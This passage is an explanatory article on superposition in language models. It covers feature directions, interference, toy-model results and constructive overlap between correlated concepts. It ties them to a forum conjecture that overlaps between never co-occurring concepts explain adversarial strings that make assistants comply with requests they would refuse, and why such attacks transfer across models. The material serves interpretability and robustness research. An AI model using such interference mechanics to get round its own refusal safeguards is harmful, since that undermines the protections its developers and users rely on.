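# How language models arrange correlated and never co-occurring concepts in activation space, and the weaknesses this leaves

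## Concepts as directions, and what happens when directions overlap

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, assigns each token a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of layers that revise them. The numbers at a given layer are its activations. Meta's Llama 3 8B uses 4,096 numbers for each token, so each list is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Later layers get all their information about the text from these points.

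Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside such networks, and they want to know how a point in this space represents a concept. They use the word "concept" loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts any distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts as a concept, whether or not people have a name for it. The simplest arrangement would give every concept its own neuron, or position in the list. Some neurons do respond to a single concept, but many others respond to several with nothing obvious in common. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which introduced much of the field's vocabulary, noted that single-concept neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

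Researchers therefore look at directions instead. Moving along a direction changes many neurons at once, raising the first number a little, lowering the second a lot, and so on. A feature is a concept, or property of the input, that the network represents as a direction. When a text is in French, for example, the activation moves along the "French" direction, and the distance it moves is the strength of the feature. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

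According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its strength:

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here h is the activation, vᵢ is the direction of feature i (an arrow of length 1), aᵢ is that feature's strength, and n is the number of features. In any one passage, nearly all the strengths are zero, because the passage covers very few of the subjects a model can handle.

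Simple linear classifiers recover many concepts from activations, and adding a direction to an activation can change a model's output in the expected way. Barez and colleagues take these results as support for a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have linear directions. They also list counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a universal law. Describing concepts by the angles between them depends on this approximation, because a concept without a single direction has no single angle to another concept.

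### Cosines and readouts

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is the dot product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, it equals the dot product.

A cosine slightly above zero means an angle somewhat below 90 degrees. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees, 0.25 to about 76 and 0.49 to about 61. People who write that correlated concepts have a "small positive angle" mean that the cosine is small and positive, not that the directions almost coincide, which would give a cosine near 1.

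Overlap matters because later parts of the network have to extract single features from the mixture. In the simplest case a later part projects the activation onto the direction vⱼ, and the value it obtains is the readout of feature j. Put the sum above in place of h and multiply out. Feature j contributes aⱼ times the dot product of vⱼ with itself, which is just aⱼ, since the arrow has length 1. Every other feature contributes its strength times its own dot product with vⱼ:

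readout of j = vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), where the sum runs over all features i other than j

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the readout in this form and call the sum interference. A feature adds to the sum only if it is active and its direction is not perpendicular to vⱼ. A positive dot product raises the readout of j, and a negative one lowers it. The directions are fixed but the strengths vary with the input, so the same overlap can be harmless on many texts and cause an error on another.

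A network can write a feature along one direction and read it along another. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish a feature's representation vector, which the feature adds to the activation, from its probe vector, which a later layer uses to read it. Interference then depends on the dot product between one feature's probe vector and another feature's representation vector. They construct cases in which all the representation vectors point in almost the same direction and every feature is still readable, but these cases require long vectors. If both kinds of vector have length 1 and the permitted error is small, each feature's probe and representation vectors nearly coincide, and the vectors of different features are nearly perpendicular. A large cosine between two representation vectors is therefore a reason to suspect interference,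 but it does not measure it.

Angles also depend on the coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could apply a linear transformation to a word embedding and undo it in the weights that follow without changing the model's behaviour. Unless the transformation only rotates the space, it will usually change the angles between directions. Bau's university lecture *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2024) describes one response, in which Park, Choe and Veitch replace the ordinary dot product with a corrected one, under which concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular.

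### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose three features, A, B and C, are represented by arrows of length 1 on a sheet of paper, pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and each feature is either off (0) or on (1). Every pair of arrows has a dot product of −0.5. If only A is on, the readouts are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and for C. Applying a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, then gives the correct values, so two dimensions can carry three features without error when only one is on. If A and B are both on, their readouts each fall to 0.5. If all three are on, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when every feature is off, so later layers cannot distinguish the two inputs.

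If we turn C around to point at 60 degrees, midway between A and B, its dot product with each of them is 0.5. C then has a readout of 0.5 whenever A is on by itself. A threshold sets that readout to zero by subtracting 0.5 from every readout (a negative bias) and then applying the ReLU.

| Features on | Readouts of A, B, C | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0 |
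| C | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |

When the features occur one at a time, the network identifies each of them correctly, at half strength, which a later weight can double. But arrows A and B add up to an arrow of length 1 at 60 degrees, which is C. The network therefore cannot distinguish an input with A and B on from one with only C on, and tests on single features would not reveal this fault.

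Elhage and colleagues showed that the evenly spaced triangle is the best layout for three equally important and equally sparse features, so training on single features would not normally produce this second layout. The example shows only that a layout can work perfectly on all of a network's training data and still fail on a new combination of familiar features.

### Why overlap is unavoidable and usually tolerable

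A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more than d features has to let some directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B has a separate output direction for each of the more than 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, in a space of only 4,096 dimensions.

The claim that language models represent more features than they have dimensions is an inference. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that language models show strong superposition and that their losses fit a simple model of it. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis, arguing that neurons can respond to several concepts for other reasons.

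Concepts can share a high-dimensional space with far less overlap than they would on a flat plane. Two directions chosen at random in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in size, which puts them within one degree of perpendicular. Garg and colleagues use a standard argument to count how many such directions fit. They fill every vector with random signs, bound the probability that any one pair has a cosine larger than some limit μ, and add up that probability over all pairs. This shows that a space with d dimensions has room for at least on the order of exp(dμ²/4) directions. For 4,096 dimensions, that is tens of thousands of directions at a limit of 0.1, billions at 0.15, and hundreds of quadrillions at 0.2.

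The same arithmetic gives a baseline for judging measured angles. A cosine of 0.1 is about six times the typical value for two random directions in a space of that size, so even a cosine this small between two particular concepts needs an explanation. This assumes that the model spreads its directions evenly over all its dimensions, which may not be true.

Small cosines alone don't keep interference low, because many small contributions can add up. Sparsity limits the sum, since only a few features are active at a time. If ten other features are active at strength 1, and none has a cosine above 0.1 with feature j, the interference can still reach 1 in the worst case, when all ten push the readout of feature j the same way. That is as large as a genuine signal. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, most of the contributions cancel and the typical interference is about 0.05. Ordinary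 text may stay near the typical figure, but someone searching for a harmful input can look for one that causes interference anywhere up to the worst case. Garg and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions needed to guarantee small errors even in the worst case grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, though only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

The threshold removes any remaining interference that leaves an inactive feature's readout below it, so negative interference on an inactive feature is harmless. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, superposition appeared only when a ReLU followed the readout. But the network learns the threshold from the interference that its training data produce. Any readout above the threshold passes through, whatever the cause, and the threshold cannot restore an active feature that negative interference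 has pushed down.

Some interference does not need to be removed. If two features are usually active together, a positive contribution from one to the other's readout moves that readout towards its correct value. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues call this constructive interference in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). Whether an overlap helps or harms therefore depends on how often the two features are active together.

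### Four ways for two features to be related

If two features are each active on 1 percent of tokens, chance alone would make them coincide on 1 percent of 1 percent of tokens, or 100 in a million. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

| Relation | Tokens per million with both active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positively correlated | More than 100 | December and Christmas |
| Independent | About 100 | A mention of rain and a sentence with a semicolon |
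| Negatively correlated | Fewer than 100, but some | Legal wording and teenage slang |
| Never co-occurring | None | A date in January and the same date in July |

Features that never co-occur are as negatively correlated as their frequencies allow, but if they are rare, their correlation coefficient is still close to zero. For two features that are each active 1 percent of the time and never together, it is about −0.01, and for rarer features it is even closer to zero. Complete exclusion therefore looks almost the same as independence, so a study that sorts pairs by their correlation coefficient has not tested what happens to pairs that never co-occur. Elhage and colleagues call a set of features "anticorrelated" when only one of them can be active at a time, so these features are never co-occurring in the sense used in the table.

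Two features may never co-occur for either of two reasons. Some exclude each other by meaning, as two months do for a single date. Others could occur together but don't in the available data. For example, someone could write a tax form in the style of a sea shanty, but a given collection of text may not contain one. Two independent features that are each active on one token in a million would coincide about once in a trillion tokens, so many pairs of rare concepts are missing from any corpus through rarity alone. A sensible new request can easily combine a pair of this second kind. Activating two mutually exclusive features at once takes a stranger input, one that activates both even though at most one applies.

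### Finding the directions

Nobody knows a language model's feature directions in advance, so researchers usually look for candidates with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the model's activations. Its encoder turns each activation into a much longer list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions from a learned dictionary, each multiplied by its coefficient. The training objective penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and, in the standard version, the total size of the coefficients, which drives most of them to zero. Researchers use the dictionary directions as estimates of the vᵢ and the coefficients as estimates of the aᵢ, which lets them compute the cosine between two features and how often they are active together.

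*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the dictionary directions as candidates and rejects the idea that an SAE reveals the one true set. In feature absorption, one of the faults that Barez and colleagues describe, a specific feature takes over part of a general one, and the general one stops firing whenever the specific one fires. Suppose an SAE learns "animal" and "dog" in this way. The dog direction now contains some of the animal direction, so their cosine is positive, but the two coefficients are never active together. They would look like concepts that never co-occur but have overlapping directions, even though every dog is an animal.

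### The hypothesis in four links

The conjecture that joins these pieces together comes from a forum comment. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argued that an AI assistant is something like a character that a language model simulates. Their essay touches on attacks in which an odd string of text leads an assistant to comply with requests it would normally refuse. A reader replied in 2026 with another possible explanation for some of these attacks, which the reader had heard elsewhere and called an "unproven theory". It has four links:

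1. Training gives positively correlated concepts directions with a cosine somewhat above zero.
2. Concepts that never occur together in the training data may share directions or a subspace, because their overlap does no harm there.
3. An input that does combine such concepts produces interference that training never had occasion to correct, and the model makes an error.
4. Models trained on similar data have similar overlaps, so an input that causes an error in one model may cause it in another.

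The claim about correlated concepts is in dispute even for the simplest networks, since the toy models of Elhage and colleagues tended to keep correlated features perpendicular while there was room. An explanation of attacks could work without that claim, but it does need concepts that never occur together to share directions. The readout formula places a condition on this sharing that the comment does not mention. Even if features i and j never occur together, many training inputs contain i alone, and on every one of them a positive dot product between the two directions raises the readout of the absent feature j.

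Overlap between two concepts' directions can therefore cause errors even if the concepts never occur together. The overlap is harmless if the dot product is negative, as in an antipodal pair (two features in exactly opposite directions), or if it is small enough for the threshold to remove. It may also be harmless if other active features let later layers determine which of the two concepts is present. Otherwise, a large positive overlap would cause errors on ordinary text, and training would tend to reduce it. The type of overlap also affects how the model fails. If two opposite features become active together, they cancel and the model loses both. Two features that each partly point towards a third can make the third appear when it is absent, as A and B did with C.

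Stevinson and colleagues also point out that attackers can activate features in combinations that natural data never produce. But a new combination alone can't be enough to make a model fail, because people constantly give language models requests that mix topics in unprecedented ways and mostly get sensible answers. For the conjecture to hold, the features in particular combinations must together cause enough interference to cross a threshold or suppress a feature that matters.

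The forum comment's explanation of why errors transfer between models relies on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that separately trained models converge on similar internal representations. Barez and colleagues find weaker support for convergence in representations than in the algorithms that models implement, and they note that the usual measures of similarity have proved fragile. Errors could still transfer without full convergence if two models had the same harmful overlaps, which the same gaps in their training data might produce.

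## First view: overlap is a cost, so correlated concepts are kept apart while there is room

The argument about correlated concepts began with networks small enough to inspect completely. Elhage and colleagues invented the features, chose how often each one occurred, and trained networks to pass them through a layer with fewer dimensions than features. They could calculate the angle between any two features from the trained weights. In their account, overlap is a drawback, justified only when it makes room for more features.

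### The toy network and its data

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Feature i is usually 0. With probability p it is active, and its strength is then a random number between 0 and 1. (The paper works with the probability of being off, S, so p = 1 − S.) The network multiplies x by a matrix W to get an activation h = Wx with only d numbers, where d is smaller than n. It then tries to recover the original list:

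x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i, and training also sets its length. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives the readouts, and the bias b and the ReLU supply the threshold.

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which is the squared error of each recovered feature, weighted by an importance Iᵢ and added up over features and inputs:

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

A feature's importance stands for how much it would help a real network with its task. The loss contains no term for angles, so any angles that appear after training are there because they reduce errors on this kind of data.

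### Feature benefit and interference

If we remove the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like the sum of two parts:

Σ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)², where the second sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j

The first part of the loss, which Elhage and colleagues call feature benefit, falls as the network represents more features at full length. The second part, interference, squares the dot product, so positive and negative overlaps of the same size raise the loss equally. The network therefore does best when it gives the d most important features perpendicular directions and drops the rest.

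The ReLU changes this, and sorting the inputs by the number of active features shows how. With five independent features and p = 0.05, about 77 percent of inputs have no active feature, 20 percent have exactly one and only 2 percent have more. Inputs with a single active feature therefore dominate the loss. If that feature has strength 1, the two parts become:

Σ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

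The interference part is now zero whenever Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ is zero or less. A negative dot product adds nothing to the loss, and a negative bias cancels the effect of a small positive one. The bias also lowers the active feature's readout, but longer arrows compensate for that.

The smallest example stores two features in one dimension as an antipodal pair, W = [1, −1]. If only the first feature is active, at strength 0.8, the readouts are 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU changes the −0.8 to 0, so both values are correct. If both features are active, at strengths 0.8 and 0.3, the activation is 0.5 and the network returns 0.5 and 0, so both values are wrong.

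An antipodal pair produces error only when both features are active, and its squared error then averages 1/3. Dropping the second feature also produces an average squared error of 1/3, but on every input where that feature is active. If the features are independent and each is active with probability p, the average error per input is therefore p²/3 for the antipodal pair and p/3 for dropping a feature. At p = 0.05, the pair's error is one-twentieth as large. If the two features always activate together, both options have an average error of p/3 and the pair has no advantage.

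### Which pairs have to overlap

Superposition makes some overlap unavoidable, but a network has some freedom in which concepts overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a lower bound on the total overlap. For n vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, the squared dot products between different vectors add up to at least n(n − d)/d, counting each pair in both orders. The bound does not determine how that total is divided among the pairs.

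When all features are independent, equally frequent and equally important, there is no reason for one pair to overlap rather than another. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent 400 such features in 30 dimensions and found that the features formed small, regular groups, including antipodal pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Features overlapped within a group, but different groups tended to occupy perpendicular subspaces and so did not interfere. Correlation between features affects which ones end up in the same group.

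To create correlation, the same researchers used sets of features that switch on and off together. They made one random draw to decide whether a whole set was active, then drew a strength for each active feature separately. They give the example of an image classifier, which might have one set of features for animals (fur, ears, eyes) and another for buildings (corners, windows, doors). Their results follow what they call an "order of preferences". Correlated features are perpendicular if possible. If not, they lie side by side, and if there is too little capacity even for that, they merge.

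### Perpendicular while there is room

The simplest design has two correlated pairs of features, A with B and C with D, in two dimensions. Training places A at right angles to B, and C at right angles to D, so the overlap has to fall between the pairs. Suppose A points at 0 degrees, B at 90, C at 180 and D at 270. When A and B are active at strengths a and b, the four readouts are a, b, −a and −b, and the ReLU correctly sets the last two to zero. Two dimensions can therefore carry four features without error, as long as the two pairs are not active at the same time. If A were opposite B instead, they would interfere on every input that contained both.

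A larger network showed the same pattern. It had two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, and the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular even though the network had twice as many features as dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement a local almost-orthogonal basis.

The bound above requires the squared dot products between 20 features in ten dimensions to add up to at least 20. Two sets of ten reach this minimum when the features within each set are exactly perpendicular to one another, and all the overlap is then between the sets. Keeping correlated features apart by putting them in the same set therefore adds nothing to the total overlap, but moves it to pairs of features that are rarely active together.

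This would be convenient for interpretability, because on a narrow range of text a researcher might be able to treat the active features as if they did not overlap. But Elhage and colleagues warn that local bases are not enough for claims about safety, which have to hold for the full range of inputs and for inputs unlike the training data. In the layout with four features, an input that activates A, B, C and D at equal strength produces an activation of zero. Such inputs were rare in training because the pairs switched on independently, so their errors contributed little to the loss.

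The paper also includes a test of adversarial inputs and experiments with features that never occur together, which tend to take opposite directions. Both are relevant to later steps in the hypothesis.

### Side by side when there is not

Three correlated pairs cannot all fit the two-dimensional layout described above, because they contain six features and two antipodal pairs hold only four. Elhage and colleagues instead obtained a hexagon, with the members of each pair at neighbouring corners. Neighbours in a regular hexagon are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5.

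Six independent features would not settle into a hexagon, and the readouts show why. In this example, features A to F are placed at 60-degree intervals, the pairs are A and B, C and D, and E and F, and every active feature has strength 1.

| Active | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| C alone | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

When C and D are active together, C raises the readout of B by 0.5 and D lowers it by 0.5, so B stays at zero. The ReLU removes the negative values, so the only remaining error is that C and D are 50% too large. Shortening the arrows corrects most of this error. If C were active alone, as an independent feature would be, B and D would both appear half present.

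A small calculation for a single pair reproduces the whole order of preference. Assume that two features always come on together, that their strengths are independent, that the bias is zero, and that the two arrows have the same length, chosen to make the error as small as possible. The average squared error each time the pair is active is then:

| Angle between the two directions | Cosine | Squared error |
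|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees | 0 | 0 |
| 60 degrees | 0.5 | 0.036 |
| 0 degrees (merged) | 1 | 0.083 |
| 120 degrees | −0.5 | 0.083 |
| 180 degrees | −1 | 0.29 |

For cosines of equal size, a positive overlap does less harm than a negative one. Because the two features are always active together, a positive overlap mainly distorts the scale of the readout, while a negative one pushes the readout towards zero when it should be high. Both are worse than the perpendicular layout, which has no error.

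The first link of the hypothesis, that training gives positively correlated concepts directions with a cosine somewhat above zero, therefore needs a qualification. In these networks, correlated features are perpendicular when there is room, and have a positive cosine when making them perpendicular would cause worse interference elsewhere.

### Merging

In the hexagon experiment, some pairs of features "collapsed" into the same direction. Elhage and colleagues attributed these collapses to a failure of optimisation. They then showed that collapse can also be the better solution if the features are active often enough.

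The merged direction is a principal component. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most and keeps the strongest. For a correlated pair with strengths a and b, these directions are the sum, (a + b)/√2, and the difference, (a − b)/√2. When a pair in this experiment is active, the sum accounts on average for seven eighths of the total squared strength and the difference for one eighth. A network with room for only one number per pair therefore loses least by keeping the sum. Later layers can then detect that the pair is present but cannot determine which member is stronger.

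With three pairs in two dimensions, the number of merged pairs depended on how often each pair was active. The ranges are approximate.

| Chance that a pair is active | Layout |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | No pair merged (the hexagon) |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
| Above 0.5 | Closest to PCA |

Concepts merge when pairs are active more often because more inputs then have two or more pairs active at once. When each pair has a 0.05 chance of being active, fewer than 1 percent of inputs do, and at 0.5, half do. Interference between the pairs then becomes the larger problem, and using fewer distinct directions reduces it. The table's numbers do not carry over to a language model, because they describe three pairs in two dimensions. If they did, most concepts in text would fall at the end of the table where nothing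 merges, since most are far rarer than one token in twenty.

Correlated features also merged temporarily during training. In networks with two sets of three correlated features and three dimensions, Elhage and colleagues saw a PCA-like solution form first. The feature directions later separated, often into an octahedron whose opposite corners belonged to different sets. Stopping training early could therefore leave large positive cosines that further training would have removed.

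A large positive cosine also doesn't prove that two features are correlated. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, the DeepMind researcher Tom McGrath solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, leaving out the bias. When both features are important and frequently active, the best solution gives them nearly the same direction even if they are independent, because features that are each active most of the time are often active together.

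Frequency can change angles in other ways. Five equally frequent, independent features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon. If one becomes more frequent, the other four move away from it. If one instead becomes about two and a half times rarer than the rest, the other four form two antipodal pairs and the rare feature loses its direction. To attribute a measured angle to correlation, one has to account for how common the two concepts are.

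### The assumption behind the result

Perpendicular directions help only if the two features carry different information. In these experiments they do, because the paired features switch on together but take independent strengths. The correlation coefficient of a rarely active pair is therefore about 0.75 rather than 1, and the network lowers its loss by preserving the difference between the two strengths. If the strengths were identical, the network could merge the two features without increasing its loss.

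Correlated concepts in text also differ from the toy pairs because they often appear separately. Many passages contain "December" or "Christmas" but not both, and a positive overlap between the two would make the absent concept look present in each of those passages. The members of a toy pair always appear together, so their overlap never causes this error. In this respect, a positive overlap does less harm in the toy data than it would in a language model.

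In another respect, the paired data make overlap look less useful. Prieto and colleagues point out that all principal components in these data carry significant variance, so PCA can only place the two members of a pair on top of each other. With three independent pairs, for example, the three sums are equally strong, and fewer than three components cannot summarise them. In real text, a word is correlated with many other words to different degrees, and a modest number of components can capture much of that pattern. Directions that follow those components can be close without coinciding. The next section covers Prieto and colleagues' experiments with word lists from real text, which start from this difference.

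The toy sets are also simpler than the correlations in language. Each toy feature belongs to one set, and the sets are independent, so overlap should go between features from different sets. In language, "December" occurs with Christmas, snow, financial year-ends and the other months, and each of those occurs with further concepts. A network cannot divide all these concepts into separate sets and confine overlap to pairs from different sets.

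Running out of room also has a different effect in a space of thousands of dimensions. On a plane, adding a third pair of features forces some correlated features from 90 degrees apart to 60. A model with 4,096 dimensions may have too many concepts to keep them all at exact right angles, but it could still keep the cosines between correlated concepts to a few hundredths. The toy results therefore don't predict how large those cosines should be in a language model. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure about their results on geometry.

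### Who keeps this view and who has revised it

Researchers from Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated the basic results of Elhage and colleagues' paper and parts of its work on phase changes, independent features and learning. In their comments on the paper's web page, the researchers don't mention the experiments with correlated features.

Theorists still treat overlap as noise. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same toy network with 10,000 independent and equally important features, 50 of them active on average. They treated the interference on each feature as random noise and asked how wide the layer must be for every feature to get a direction. In narrow layers, some features were barely represented even though all were equally frequent. The width needed to represent every feature grew roughly in proportion to the number of active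 features, with a logarithmic correction for the total number of features. This result defines "room" more precisely, at least for independent features. Because no two features were correlated, the experiment did not test the order of preference.

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) proved for the toy network that when features use up all the available capacity, each lies in a single subspace and interferes only with other features there. They still treat overlap as a drawback of compression for unrelated concepts that seldom occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. For related concepts, such as the days of the week, they argue that a shared subspace represents the relations between them.

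*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) measures how strongly correlations determine the layout. The paper compares the cosines between class directions across ten networks trained on each kind of data, using a scale where 1 means the same pattern. For six classes in two dimensions, the average similarity was 0.18 with uncorrelated inputs, 0.47 with correlated pairs and 0.92 with correlations running across all the classes. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the figures were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80. Correlating features only in pairs, as in the experiments above, thus leaves most of a larger layout to chance, while correlations that connect all the features nearly determine it.

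How much harm overlap does also depends on the loss function. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein changed the toy loss so that it scored only one designated active feature and ignored errors on all the others. Without any ReLU, their network assigned directions in two dimensions to 100 features. When they activated each feature alone, the correct output was the largest for 31 of them, and for more than 50 when the training data were sparser. Commenters objected that this made the task too easy, since a useful network must also avoid outputting features that are absent. The objection seems right for reconstruction, but it applies less clearly to language models. Their training loss scores the probability of the correct next token, so a false feature raises the loss only to the extent that it lowers that probability.

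The main revision to this view is that overlap between correlated features is not always a cost. Shi and colleagues conclude that features often active together may need separate directions or may support each other through positive overlap, depending on the data and the training objective. Prieto and colleagues call the older account incomplete for realistic data, though their networks also made features perpendicular once the layer was wide enough. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) goes further and argues that the overlap between two features can encode how their meanings are related.

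Observations of language models also count against this view. A commenter on the forum post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* said the basic picture of independent, nearly perpendicular directions is wrong. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that groups of SAE features that are active together also lie closer together in activation space than expected by chance. If language models kept correlated concepts perpendicular wherever they could, such groups should appear only in models that had run out of room.

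## Second view: overlap between correlated concepts helps the model

Prieto and colleagues propose that features that are active together lie close to one another because some of the overlap is useful. If two concepts often occur together, the presence of one is evidence for the other, and constructive interference adds that evidence to the readout. Thresholds still have to remove harmful interference, but Prieto and colleagues argue that much of the interference on realistic data is constructive.

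### A worked example with two words

This example is an illustration, not taken from their paper. Two words, i and j, are equally common, and each is either absent (0) or present (1) in a passage. The arrows for i and j each have squared length a < 1, and their dot product is c ≥ 0. There is no bias term.

If both words are present, each readout is a + c. If only i is present, the readout of i is a, and the readout of j, which should be 0, is c. A positive c therefore brings the readouts closer to 1 when the words occur together, but makes an absent word look slightly present when they don't. The average squared error for word i is:

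P(i)(1 − a)² − 2c(1 − a)P(i and j) + c²P(j)

For a fixed a, this is smallest when:

c = P(i present | j present) × (1 − a)

The first factor is the chance of finding i in a passage that contains j. The second is how far a word's readout falls short when the word appears without the other. Suppose a is 0.8 and each word appears in half the passages that contain the other, so that the three kinds of passage in the table are equally common. Then c is 0.1, the cosine is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and the angle is about 83 degrees.

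| Words present | Readouts of i, j without overlap | Squared error | Readouts with c = 0.1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Only i | 0.8, 0 | 0.04 | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Only j | 0, 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.05 |

The overlap slightly increases the error on passages with one word, but lowers the total from 0.16 to 0.12. The best cosine for other values follows from the same formula:

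| Chance that one word accompanies the other | a = 0.95 | a = 0.8 | a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Words that seldom occur together get almost no overlap. If two words never occur together, the best value of c in this example is zero, because a positive overlap could only cause false readouts. Unequal frequencies also keep the overlap small. A rare word may always appear alongside a common one, but the common word usually appears without it, and in those passages the overlap would raise the readout of the absent rare word.

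The length of the arrows matters just as much, because constructive interference is useful only if something keeps them short. With arrows of length 1, every readout is already correct, and the best overlap is zero no matter how often the words occur together.

### Interference that completes the readout

In a layer with far more features than dimensions, lack of room can do this. The argument is easiest to follow for a network without a ReLU, whose best layout is given by principal component analysis. The matrix WᵀW, which contains the dot products between all pairs of feature directions, is then a projector: it keeps the part of the input that lies along the d strongest principal components and deletes the rest. Prieto and colleagues rearrange the readout formula to isolate the interference on feature i:

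interference on i = (1 − |Wᵢ|²) xᵢ − εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the feature's strength minus its average (the bias adds the average back), and εᵢ is the part of xᵢ that the network does not recover. If the data vary along no more than d directions, εᵢ is zero. The interference on each feature is then proportional to that feature's own strength, and it adds exactly the amount that is missing because the arrow is short.

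The earlier layout, with A at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C midway between them, illustrates this. Suppose A stands for "cat", B for "dog" and C for "pet", and every passage about pets mentions either a cat or a dog but never both, while all other passages contain none of the three words. These data vary along only two directions, so two dimensions are enough. The best arrows each have a squared length of 2/3. The dot product of "pet" with each animal is 1/3, and the dot product of "cat" with "dog" is −1/3.

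| Words present | Readout of "cat" | Readout of "dog" | Readout of "pet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" and "pet" | 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 | −1/3 + 1/3 = 0 | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 |
| "Dog" and "pet" | −1/3 + 1/3 = 0 | 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 |

When the three features occurred one at a time, these angles caused false readouts that a threshold had to remove. With the new correlations, every readout is exact without a threshold. When "cat" and "pet" occur together, "pet" supplies a third of the readout of "cat", and their contributions to the readout of the absent "dog" cancel.

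The layout is exact only for these combinations. "Cat" and "dog" without "pet" would still look like "pet" alone. Prieto and colleagues note more generally in a footnote that interference matches the signal less well on inputs whose correlations differ from those in the training data.

Real text is only approximately low-rank, meaning that a modest number of principal components capture most but not all of its variation. This leaves some error εᵢ, which can make absent features look present. A threshold can remove much of this error, so a single network can use both constructive interference and thresholds.

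Without correlations, the projector would be a poor solution. Shi and colleagues show that for n uncorrelated features of equal variance, a linear readout from d dimensions loses at least the variance of n − d features. With 10,000 features and 800 dimensions, the loss is at least 92 percent of the total variance.

### The cost of long arrows

Weight decay also pushes networks towards short arrows. This common training method pulls all weights towards zero, so if two solutions have similar errors, it favours the one with the smaller sum of squared weights. For the matrix W, this sum is the total squared length of all the arrows.

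A network that relies on thresholds to filter out interference needs an arrow of length about 1 for each feature, since the feature must produce its own readout. The squared lengths then add up to about n, the number of features the network represents. For a projector onto d dimensions, they add up to exactly d. For example, the arrows for "cat", "dog" and "pet" each have a squared length of 2/3, which gives a total of 2, while three arrows of length 1 give a total of 3.

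The difference grows with the number of features per dimension. For 10,000 words in 800 dimensions, the total squared length would be about 10,000 for the filtering solution and 800 for the projector, which averages 0.08 per word for the projector. If the data were exactly low-rank, only 8 percent of an average word's readout would come from the word itself when it is present, and the rest would come from the other words and the bias.

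Prieto and colleagues conclude that weight decay and a narrow layer push even ReLU networks towards constructive interference. This comparison of lengths assumes both solutions reconstruct the data about equally well. If the features share little variance, the projector has smaller weights but loses most of the information, and weight decay would have to be very strong to make it the better choice. Weight decay may also affect how easily unusual inputs fool a network, which is a question for the experiments on unseen combinations.

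### Twelve artificial months

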